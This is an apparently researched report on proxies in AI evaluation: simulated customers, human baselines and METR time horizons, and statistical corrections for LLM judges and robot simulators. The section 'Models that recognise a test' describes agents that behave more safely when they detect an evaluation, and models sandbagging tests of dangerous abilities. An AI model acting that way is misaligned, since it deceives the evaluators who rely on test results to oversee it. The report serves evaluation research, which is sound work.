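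Some of the first gap is probably regression to the mean. The same simulated runs also defined the difficulty levels, so a task that failed all five runs partly through bad luck would do better with any new customer. Regression to the mean explains less of the second gap, because 60% is already close to the average.

The simulated customer was also a better substitute for some people than for others. Among the American participants, the typical gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom the agent succeeded less often. Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. In matched samples of 45 failed conversations, Seshadri and colleagues blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. A developer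 who studied only the simulated failures would probably spend too little time on helping customers who make mistakes.

Sometimes a simulated customer changes the agent's work without much effect on its score. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models play the customer in 375 tasks. The agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on the customer model. The customers' most common mistake was to give information before the agent asked for it. On average, this mistake changed the agent's success rate by about four points, but in successful conversations the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls. If the task was meant to test whether an agent can find out what it needs, these successes are weak evidence that it can.

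### The order of agents

The two studies with human customers each relied on one main agent. They show that simulated customers change the level of the scores, so they leave open whether simulated customers would also rank several agents in the wrong order.

*Rufus-Air* (2026) ran four agents with three simulated customers on τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench. Changing the simulated customer moved an agent's score by up to 23.7 points, which is a good reason not to compare scores from papers that used different simulators. The ranking of the agents was more stable, and didn't change at all in one of the three domains, which is useful for anyone comparing agents within one paper. But the study had no real customers, so the ranking could be stable because the simulators share the same mistake.

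In *EIBench* (2026), a test of how well models respond to people's emotions, the rankings from two simulated users had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with each other, but only 0.82 and 0.70 with a human ranking. Most of the disagreement with the human ranking came from a few models, including two that people ranked first and second but both simulators placed in the middle. *SimulatorArena* (2025) found a similar correlation with human judgments, about 0.7, for tutoring and document writing.

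The most direct test with agents is *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, November 2026). It took 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents on projects such as web apps and games, and had six simulated users repeat them with nine agents. The simulator from *SimulatorArena* agreed best with the real users' ranking of the agents, with a tau of 0.67, meaning that six of the 36 pairs of agents were in the wrong order. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 behaved more like the original users by the paper's other measures, but its tau was 0.44, with ten pairs in the wrong order.

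A difference of four pairs among nine agents is too small to establish which simulator ranks better. The reference ranking also isn't purely human, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the users' reactions in both the real and the simulated sessions, and any bias it had in both would raise tau. Still, these results give no sign that making a simulated user more lifelike makes it better at comparing agents.

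One of the paper's examples suggests why. A user wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered the image files, and another delivered only instructions for making them with a different program. The simulated user called both results "perfect". Its feedback didn't distinguish the agent that had done the job from the one that hadn't, though it may have sounded like a real customer. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also told simulated users to approve broken work, and some existing measures of simulator quality gave them higher scores for it.

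### Models that recognise a test

A correlation measured on earlier models is weak evidence about a new model that can tell a simulator from real use and behaves differently in the two. Suppose each of ten earlier agents leaks private data as often in simulation as in real use, so the correlation is perfect. A new agent leaks data in 10% of real conversations but only 1% of those it recognises as tests. That 1% is lower than any earlier agent's rate, so the new agent looks the safest in simulation. A model could also do worse on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

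Some evidence suggests that models can tell test prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six open-weight models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the classifier picked out the test prompt more than 70% of the time. This is well short of perfect, and the classifier may partly detect a formal style of writing. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists such cues, including multiple-choice questions and well-known benchmarks that a model remembers from training. According to the paper, context matters more and format less as models get larger, so removing the obvious signs of a test may not be enough for the strongest models.

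Simulated customers can also provide cues. One in Jain and Sandhu's study began by giving its name as John Smith and its phone number as 555-123-2002 before the agent had asked for either, which few real customers do.

The evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a test change their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research in which models changed their behaviour when they judged that someone was observing their answers. But it also cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who found a gap in compliance of more than 1% in only five of 25 models, and Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour changed little when they mentioned being tested.

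Evaluators can look for such remarks in a model's written reasoning, but they often can't see that reasoning. *Propensity Inference* (2026) had to restrict this part of its analysis to the Claude 4.5 family, because for many other models the researchers had access only to summaries of the reasoning or to none of it. A developer with access to real conversations can do better by comparing the new model's behaviour in those conversations with its behaviour on similar tasks in the simulator. This comparison has to be repeated for each new model, because each may differ from the earlier ones.

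### Using a simulator without replacing reality

Evaluators can use a simulator with a good record on similar policies to reject weak candidates before spending time on real trials. But the simulator itself may cause a candidate to fail. In SIMPLER, a policy called Octo-Base had a success rate of 0% until Li, Hsu and colleagues matched the colours of the simulated arm to those of the real one. With one of the corrected versions, its success rate was 29.3%. Open-π0 would also have failed this kind of screening, though it did well in reality. Watching some of the failed attempts before dropping a candidate is therefore worthwhile, especially if the candidate was built differently from the policies in the validation study.

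Simulators are also useful for comparing variants if someone has checked the simulator's ranking for that robot, those tasks and that kind of policy, and if the differences between variants are larger than the simulator's usual errors. For customer-service agents, Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing variants broadly with simulated users, then testing them in human conversations on a smaller set that includes every domain and both easy and hard tasks. The developer should then report whether the ranking stayed the same. A simulated success rate alone shouldn't decide whether an agent meets a release threshold, because simulated and real rates can differ by 14 points or more, but a modest number of real trials can help correct the simulated rate.

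A simulator used to find failures doesn't need to estimate average performance accurately, because people can check each failure in reality. Li, Hsu and colleagues noticed how sensitive Octo-Base was to the colour of the simulated arm. They then covered the real arm in gift wrap and found that this affected Octo-Base more than another policy. Choromanski and colleagues used Veo to look for dangerous behaviour that would be hard to test safely. In one simulated scene, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block, and in another it closed a laptop with scissors still on it. Both behaviours also occurred when the researchers recreated the scenes with props.

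These checks confirm failures the simulator found, but they can't show how many it missed. For example, Veo's simulated attempts last eight seconds, so a hazard that takes a minute to develop wouldn't appear in them.

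## Human baselines and their substitutes

Some proxies replace the people researchers compare a system with, much as simulators replace the setting in which it works. If a model scores 72% on a tax law exam, researchers can find out whether it did better than accountants by giving accountants the same exam, which provides a human baseline. If they also time the accountants, they can describe the model's ability in terms of how long the work takes a person, for example by saying that it can do tasks that take a person two hours.

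Human baselines are expensive. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, used more than 800 attempts by skilled people, which took 2,529 hours. They value expert work at $143.61 an hour, based on a Google engineer's salary, so those hours would cost about $363,000.

The usual ways to save money are to test a few convenient people, hire crowdworkers instead of experts, reuse an old baseline on new questions, estimate times instead of measuring them, or have a language model play the participants. Small samples give imprecise estimates. If five colleagues average 70% on a test, with a standard deviation of 12 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average score of people like them runs from 55% to 85%, so a model that scores 80% may not be better than that average. Crowdworkers' ratings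 may not resemble experts' ratings at all, as happened with the SummEval news summaries.

An accurate human baseline can become misleading when the benchmark changes. Suppose people answered 80% of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly, and its developers later drop 600 questions that models find easy. If people got 90% of those right, they got only 65% of the remaining 400 right. A model that scores 70% on the new version did better than people on the same questions, but it looks worse than them if its score is compared with the published 80%.

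### What baseline reports leave out

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used a checklist to review 115 human baselines. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support reliable comparisons between people and models, although claims of "superhuman" performance are common.

*HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images and found similar gaps. Only 49 of the reports have a human baseline, and 47 of those give a score. One report mentions a time limit for its human annotators, and one gives the screen resolution. Both can matter a lot when the task is to read a small label on a chart. Some researchers may have controlled these conditions without reporting them, but readers can't tell.

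Developers who follow *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, state how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and how the participants' test differed from the model's. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and give another point of comparison, such as expert judgments. Reporting these details lets readers see what kind of people a claim is about, but it doesn't make a weak baseline stronger.

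### How METR turns human times into a time horizon

METR's *time horizon* is probably the best-known measure of AI progress that depends on a human baseline. A model's 50% horizon is the human length of the tasks it completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues calculated it as follows:

1. Skilled people attempted tasks that ranged from one-second choices to 30-hour software projects.
2. Each task's human time, t, was the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person took one hour and another took four, t was two hours.
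3. Each model attempted each task about eight times.
4. For each model, the researchers fitted the curve below to its successes and failures.

p(success) = σ( β(log h − log t) ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the model's horizon and β is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If the logarithms are base 2, a model with a horizon of one hour and β = 0.7 has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour one.

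The times for 148 of the 169 tasks came from people's attempts, and researchers estimated the other 21. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), they based these estimates on less formal test runs and on similar tasks. The seven longest machine learning tasks all counted as eight hours because participants had that long to get the best score they could.

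Human time is itself a proxy here for how difficult a task is for a model. Its logarithm explained about 80% of the variation between tasks in the models' average success rate. But the tasks ranged hugely in length, and a strong correlation over a wide range can hide a weak one within part of it.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty rises with the time humans need to complete it. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

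How people spent their time may be part of the reason. In a sample of 50 recordings, Kwa and colleagues found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. So two tasks of quite different difficulty could easily take similar times.

The horizon also depends on which people are timed. On a few issues from METR's code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A "two-hour task" is therefore better read as two hours of work for a skilled newcomer than for an employee who knows the project.

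A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model matches people who have two hours. Human times come only from successful attempts, and on long tasks, often more than half of the attempts failed. When Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon for the human participants, it was only about 1.5 hours, even though participants could spend up to eight hours on a task. The researchers think this figure is artificially low because the payment scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on. Still, comparing success rates and comparing task lengths can lead to different conclusions about whether a model has caught up with people.

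### Which errors change the doubling time

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. Errors in human times affect this trend only if they vary with task length. Write the true time as

true time = k × (recorded time)^γ

Taking logarithms gives log(true) = log k + γ log(recorded). Every model's horizon changes by the same rule, because the fitted curve depends on human time only through its logarithm. The constant k only shifts the trend up or down, while the exponent γ multiplies its slope, so a recorded doubling time of D becomes D/γ.

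The table shows both kinds of error for an invented series of models. In the third column, every task takes twice the recorded time. In the last column, γ is 1.25, so a one-hour task is recorded correctly, but a task recorded as 16 hours takes 32.

| Month | Recorded horizon | All times doubled | Error grows with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 14 | 4 hours | 8 hours | 5.7 hours |
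| 28 | 16 hours | 32 hours | 32 hours |
| Doubling time | 7 months | 7 months | 5.6 months |

Kwa and colleagues at METR encountered the second kind of error when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that annotators had sorted by estimated time into ranges such as "under 15 minutes" or "one to four hours". The team converted the shortest range to 3.9 minutes, but four issues from it took contractors 32.9 minutes on average. For the one-to-four-hour range, the estimate was 120 minutes and the measured average was 131.6.

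Because the time estimates were much too low for easy issues, weak models got very short horizons. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon rose about 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified but only sixfold on METR's tasks. The doubling time was about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for recent models on METR's tasks.

The error is large enough to explain this gap. Between the two ranges, the estimates differ by a factor of 31 but the measured times differ by a factor of four, which makes γ about 0.4 and increases 70 days to roughly 170. This correction is very rough because METR timed only six issues, but it shows how much a trend can depend on an error of a few minutes on the shortest tasks.

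Counting only successes probably causes an error in the opposite direction. Suppose two people finish a task in four and six hours, and two others give up but would have needed 16 hours each. The recorded time is the geometric mean of the two successes, 4.9 hours, but the mean for all four people would be 8.9. Because people fail more often on long tasks, the error makes those tasks in particular look too short, so METR may be underestimating the pace of progress.

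ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested several such errors. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people shifted horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon.

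Stronger engineers may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical engineer. This error would grow with task length, so the true doubling time would be shorter than the reported one. This possibility could not be tested without more data from METR.

### Times for tasks that few people can finish

As models improve, METR needs longer tasks, which are harder to get measured times for. In the later set of tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, an expert supplied the times for 29% of tasks because there were too few valid attempts, compared with 12% in the 2025 paper. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that times for long tasks are more likely to be guesses. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon literally. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, mainly because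 few tasks were hard enough for the model.

In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, and the harder tasks METR added are estimated to take humans far longer than the original ones.

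Estimating is reasonable here, since one timed attempt at a 100-hour task would occupy an expert for weeks and might still fail. But the recent trend then depends on how the estimators' errors grow with task length. If true times were proportional to the estimates raised to the power of 0.8, a measured doubling time of four months would really be five. Horizons would still be growing fast, so this uncertainty affects forecasts more than it affects the conclusion that models are improving quickly.

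For some work that is hard to score automatically, METR compared results directly instead of using the time people take. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. This kind of baseline supports a narrower claim, but it doesn't require anyone to guess how long good judgment takes.

### Asking a model how long a task takes

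A language model can estimate in seconds how long a task would take a person. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to do this for the tasks in 100,000 of its conversations. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken a professional 1.4 hours on average without AI, and that using Claude reduced the time by about 80%.

To check the method, Anthropic used 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects that recorded both the developers' estimates and the actual time spent. The table shows the correlation of each set of estimates with the actual times.

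| Source of estimate | Spearman | Pearson, logarithms of times |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic calls Claude's estimates "only slightly worse" than the developers'. This is fair for the rankings, but on the logarithmic scale the developers' estimates explain 45% of the variation in actual times and Claude's explain 21%. Claude was at a disadvantage because it saw only each task's title and description, while the developers knew the code and how long similar work had taken.

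Changing the wording of the prompt made little difference to Claude's estimates, which correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 between versions. This shows that the estimates are consistent, not that they are accurate.

Claude also overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. Some compression of this kind is sensible when an estimator has little information. With a correlation of 0.46, the best estimate for a task two standard deviations longer than average is only 0.92 standard deviations above the average. But compression also makes differences between tasks look smaller than they are. Claude estimated about two hours for management tasks and half an hour or less for food preparation, and Anthropic notes that the real difference may be larger.

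Compression would also distort a time horizon. Suppose a model estimates one hour for tasks that take 30 minutes and four hours for tasks that take eight hours. The estimates compress a 16-fold range into a fourfold one, so γ is 2, and a doubling time of five months in estimated hours would be 2.5 months in actual hours.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* used model estimates of how long humans would take on a set of machine learning tasks. It found that time horizons doubled about every five months, and describes this as fairly consistent with METR's doubling time of seven months. The agreement is encouraging but doesn't validate the estimates, because the results cover a different period and different tasks, and two errors could cancel each other out.

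Time horizon estimates are especially sensitive to scoring errors when success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, Claude succeeded at about 60% of API requests that would take under an hour and about 45% of those that would take over five hours. Anthropic estimated that success falls to 50% at 3.5 hours for API requests but at 19 hours in the chat product, where users can correct mistakes along the way. If success falls from 60% on half-hour tasks to 45% on eight-hour tasks, scoring that overstates success by five percentage points lengthens the estimated 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.5.

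*Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a METR note, follows Anthropic in calculating time savings by dividing the estimated time without AI by the estimated time with it. The ratio is still correct if both estimates are 50% too high, but if only the estimate without AI is, a real twofold saving looks threefold. Anthropic tested Claude's estimates against actual times only for software work done without AI, so the test provides little evidence about the ratio or about other occupations.

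### Simulated participants

Researchers have also used language models to replace participants. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions for 476 experimental effects correlated at 0.85 with the real effects. The correlation was about as high for unpublished experiments, so GPT-4 was probably not just reproducing results from its training data.

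A *digital twin* is a harder test because it uses detailed information about one real person to predict that person's answers. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Toubia and colleagues, 2025) compared people with their twins in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation was only about 0.2, so the twins explained about 4% of the variation between people. Rich personal data helped the model predict relative differences between people, but did little to improve its predictions of exact answers or population averages.

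These results are compatible. If a message raises support for a policy from 50% to 55%, a simulation can predict the five-point increase without identifying anyone who changed their mind. Averaging also removes many errors about individuals, as it removes many of a judge's errors on single answers.

A team with fifty possible messages could therefore reasonably use simulated participants to choose ten for a real survey, if the topic and population resemble those in the earlier experiments. The correlation of 0.85 doesn't show that the predicted effects are the right size, because it would be the same if every prediction were doubled. It is also weak evidence about which of two similar messages works better. The digital twin results are a good reason not to use a simulation to predict how a particular customer or patient would respond.

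Peng and colleagues also found that twins' answers varied less than real people's, which would be a serious problem if twins served as a human baseline. Suppose people's test scores are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, while simulated people's scores have the same mean but a standard deviation of 8. A model that scores 75 beats 84% of real people but 97% of simulated ones, so the simulated baseline overstates the model's rank even though its mean is correct.

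Both studies tested survey and experimental responses rather than skilled work. To simulate accountants taking an exam, a language model would have to make the mistakes accountants make, at the same rate, and avoid using knowledge they lack. Without evidence that it can do this, a higher score than the simulated accountants got shows only that one model did better than another model's imitation of accountants.

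## Combining a cheap proxy with a small gold sample

A team can combine the proxy with the gold standard by scoring thousands of items with the proxy, scoring a few hundred random ones with both, and using the proxy's errors on those few hundred to correct its overall average. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *No Free Lunch* that survey researchers have long used the same formula under the name *difference estimator*.

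### The correction, step by step

Suppose a company wants to know how often its customer-service model answers correctly.

1. An LLM judge marks 10,000 of the model's answers and passes 78%.
2. Experts mark another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same source, and accept 70%.
3. The judge marks those 200 too and passes 76%, so it is six points too generous.
4. The corrected estimate is 78 − 6 = 72%.

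Write P for an average proxy score and G for an average gold score:

estimate = P_large + (G_small − P_small)

Over many random samples, P_large and P_small have the same average, so they cancel and leave the average of G_small, which is the true score. The estimate is therefore unbiased however poor the judge is. If the judge passes every answer, the formula gives 100 + (70 − 100), which is the experts' 70%. But the experts have to mark a random sample. If they mark only answers that look suspicious, the judge's errors on those are a poor guide to its errors on the rest.

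A poor judge makes the estimate less precise. With n gold labels and N other items that only the judge scores, the estimate's variance is Var(P)/N + Var(G − P)/n, where P is the judge's score for a single item and G is its gold label. If the judge decides by tossing a coin, Var(G − P) is larger than Var(G), and the company would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge and using the experts' 70%.

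*PPI++* (2023) introduced a tuned version that can give the judge less weight:

estimate = G_small + λ(P_large − P_small)

With λ = 1 this is the original formula, and with λ = 0 it leaves out the judge. With λ = 0.5, the company's estimate is 71%. The difference in brackets is zero on average, so any λ chosen in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. Zhang and colleagues predicted benchmark scores with the AIPW method, which has the same form. This helps explain why AIPW still worked on stronger models when most of the other methods didn't.

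### What a correlation buys

When proxy scores are plentiful, P_large hardly varies, and the variance of the tuned estimate is

( Var(G) − 2λ Cov(G, P) + λ² Var(P) ) / n

This variance is smallest when λ = Cov(G, P)/Var(P), where it equals Var(G)(1 − ρ²)/n. Here ρ is the correlation between gold and proxy scores across individual items. The n gold labels then give the same variance as n/(1 − ρ²) gold labels would without a proxy.

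| Per-item correlation (ρ) | Each gold label is worth | Labels needed instead of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 364 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 300 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 204 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 76 |

Dorner and colleagues prove that, for pass/fail scores, no unbiased method can do better than this from the scores alone.

The correlation in the formula has to be calculated from answers by the model being evaluated, so a model-level correlation can't be used. The invented judge correlated at 0.96 with human graders across models only because both sets of scores reflected each model's overall quality. Within any one model, ρ is 0 and the judge saves no labels, but putting 0.96 into the formula would suggest that one human label combined with the judge was as informative as almost 13 human labels alone. A per-item correlation pooled over several models can also mislead, since some of it comes from differences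 between the models.

Mani and colleagues show that tuning can give a worse estimate than using gold labels alone when there are too few labels, because the team has to estimate λ from the same small sample. *PPI++* describes its method as essentially never worse. If scores are normally distributed, the method helps only when ρ exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.10 with 100. Using the same labels to choose λ and to estimate the score also introduces a slight bias and tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. One remedy is to choose λ on half the labels, estimate the score on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two results.

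### A worked budget

Suppose a team wants to estimate the accuracy of a model that is right about half the time, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, or a 95% interval of about ±5. With gold labels alone, the team needs 0.25/0.025² = 400 labels. With unlimited proxy scores that correlate with the gold labels at ρ = 0.7, it needs 204 gold labels.

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts the cost of a human judgment at $5. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) uses an estimate of $24 for judging one model on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, or about three cents per instruction. Specialists cost far more. According to *Metric Match* (2026), an oncologist's labelling can cost up to $500 an hour, and some tasks take several hours.

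| Plan | Gold labels | Judge scores | Cost at $5 a label | Cost at $500 a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels only | 400 | 0 | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Some judge scores | 220 | 2,720 | $1,182 | $110,082 |
| Many judge scores | 206 | 20,206 | $1,636 | $103,606 |

All three plans give the same precision. At $5 a label, the second plan is about the cheapest possible, because another 17,000 judge scores would cost more than the 14 labels they would save. At $500 a label, the extra scores are well worth buying. These costs exclude having the model answer the extra questions.

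Comparing two models on the same questions works the same way, except that G and P become differences between the two models' scores. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) points out that the correlation between these differences can be much higher or lower than the correlation for either model alone. Suppose two versions of a model differ in correctness on 20% of questions. Without the judge, a team needs gold labels for both answers to about 3,900 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement. If the judge's differences correlate at 0.7 with the experts', the team needs about 2,000 questions, which are still expensive to label.

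### The factor-two limit

The largest possible ρ depends on how good the judge is relative to the model. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge's agreement with the gold standard is at least 50% but no higher than the model's true pass rate, then ρ² is at most 0.5. Adding the judge's scores can then at most double the effective number of gold labels, however many answers the judge scores.

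For example, suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. The judge is most informative if it rejects all 100 wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 100 right ones. Even then, half its rejections are false alarms, and ρ² is 0.44. Each gold label combined with the judge's verdicts is then worth 1.8 gold labels used alone.

High agreement alone doesn't guarantee any saving. A judge that rejects a random tenth of this model's answers agrees with the gold standard 82% of the time and gets the model's score exactly right on average. But its verdicts are unrelated to which answers are wrong, so ρ is 0.

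Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving on MMLU for several combinations of judge and model. It stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It also stayed below two in some cases the theorem doesn't cover, such as GPT-4 judging the weaker Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and experts' preferences as the gold standard, the factor came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts increased the saving on MMLU, but the factor was still below two for the strongest model tested.

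The theorem doesn't cover tasks that are much easier to check than to do. Suppose a model gets 30% of programming problems wrong, and a checker that runs tests misjudges 5% of correct programs and 5% of incorrect ones. Then ρ² is 0.78, and each gold label combined with the checker is as informative as about 4.6 gold labels alone. More generally, if the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit on this multiplier is 2/ε, which is four when the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model.

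### Correcting a pass/fail judge with its error rates

Another correction, which comes from medical screening, uses the judge's *sensitivity* (the share of right answers it passes) and *specificity* (the share of wrong answers it rejects). If b is the model's true pass rate, then

raw score = b × sensitivity + (1 − b)(1 − specificity)

Solving for b gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

b = (raw score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

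*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the correction with a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If a model is right half the time, this judge passes 60% of its answers, and the formula recovers the true rate, (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 50%. The judge overrates models that are right less than 75% of the time and underrates better ones.

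*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction to estimate how often pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. It applied an automatic classifier with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 to 65,704 pairs. With those figures, the correction lowers a raw rate of 5% to 2.1%, because most of the apparent matches are false positives.

The correction is often less precise than the alternatives. For Lee and colleagues' judge and a model that is right half the time, 200 random gold labels and unlimited judge scores give these intervals:

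| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Gold labels only | ±6.9 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | ±8.9 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | ±6.0 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | ±5.5 |

Here the team would get a better estimate by averaging its 200 gold labels and ignoring the judge's scores than by using the second method. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the prediction-powered estimate also beats the second method in large samples. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons and found none accurate enough for the sensitivity-specificity correction to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

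One advantage of the sensitivity-specificity correction is that it can work with gold labels from an older model whose accuracy was different, provided the judge's error rates haven't changed. Suppose the old model was right 75% of the time and the judge had no bias on its answers. The new model is right 50% of the time, but the judge passes 60% of its answers. The prediction-powered estimate would subtract the old bias of zero and give 60%, while the sensitivity-specificity correction would give the correct 50%.

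That last condition often fails. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using Mistral Large as the judge. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus one (0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect judge) was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was actually 4.8 points better.

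| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Sharing error rates made the comparison worse than no correction, because the formula magnifies any mismatch by dividing it by a number that is small when the judge is poor. The tuned estimate got the direction right but was about ten points too high. A second judge gave nearly the same result, so a likely cause of the overestimate is an unrepresentative set of labelled questions.

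On mathematics questions, the judge's accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two models, but applying the same error rates to both put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically tied. A team should therefore measure the judge's error rates on each model's own answers. Once it has those labels, the tuned estimate will usually give a more precise answer.

### Where to spend the gold labels

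Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out the best share of items to send to the gold standard. If the team chooses them at random and leaves λ at 1, the share is

√( (proxy cost / gold cost) × E / (Var(G) − E) )

where E is the average squared difference between proxy and gold scores. For pass/fail marks, E is simply the share of items on which the two disagree. With labels at $5, judge scores at three cents and a model that is right half the time, a judge that disagrees on 10% of answers calls for gold labels on about 6% of them. At 20% disagreement the share rises to about 15%, and at around 25% the team should stop using the judge. For a model that is right 90% of the time, Var(G) is only 0.09, so even a judge with 90% agreement isn't worth three cents unless the team tunes λ.

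Angelopoulos and colleagues also vary each answer's chance of getting a gold label, with a higher chance for answers the judge will probably get wrong. To keep the estimate unbiased, they weight each correction by the inverse of the answer's chance of selection. The correction for an answer with a 10% chance counts ten times, and the correction for one with a 50% chance counts twice.

This method needed about 40% of the usual budget to estimate GPT-4's win rate against Claude 2.1 with a typical error of five points. But the "gold" labels were the majority verdicts of ten runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the proxy was a smaller Google model trained to predict them, so the saving with human labels could be much smaller. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, targeting difficult answers was only slightly better than choosing answers at random.

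*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) also used a model, GPT-5, as its gold standard, with a judge about 16 times cheaper as the proxy. Sending about 17% of items to GPT-5 would have given the most precision for the budget. The study sent 5% and reports 94% accuracy in ranking, at a fourteenth of the cost of using GPT-5 for every item. That seems sensible for coarse ranking.

These methods don't help much when the judge is poor. *The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that search for documents before answering, added large numbers of GPT-4o-mini's labels to 200 human-annotated samples. The judge passed so many bad results that its labels could not replace even a modest number of extra human ones.

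### Robot trials with an imperfect simulator

The same method works with a simulator as the proxy. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm pick up toy kitchen objects, reproduced 60 of the real trials in simulation, and added hundreds or thousands of simulation-only trials. They tested two policies, the general-purpose π0 and one trained on a single task, with objects starting in either three or four positions.

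| Policy | Per-trial correlation | Most the formula allows | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task policy | 0.70 | 49% | Over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | 35% | Over 20% |
| π0, three positions | −0.05 | 0% | None |

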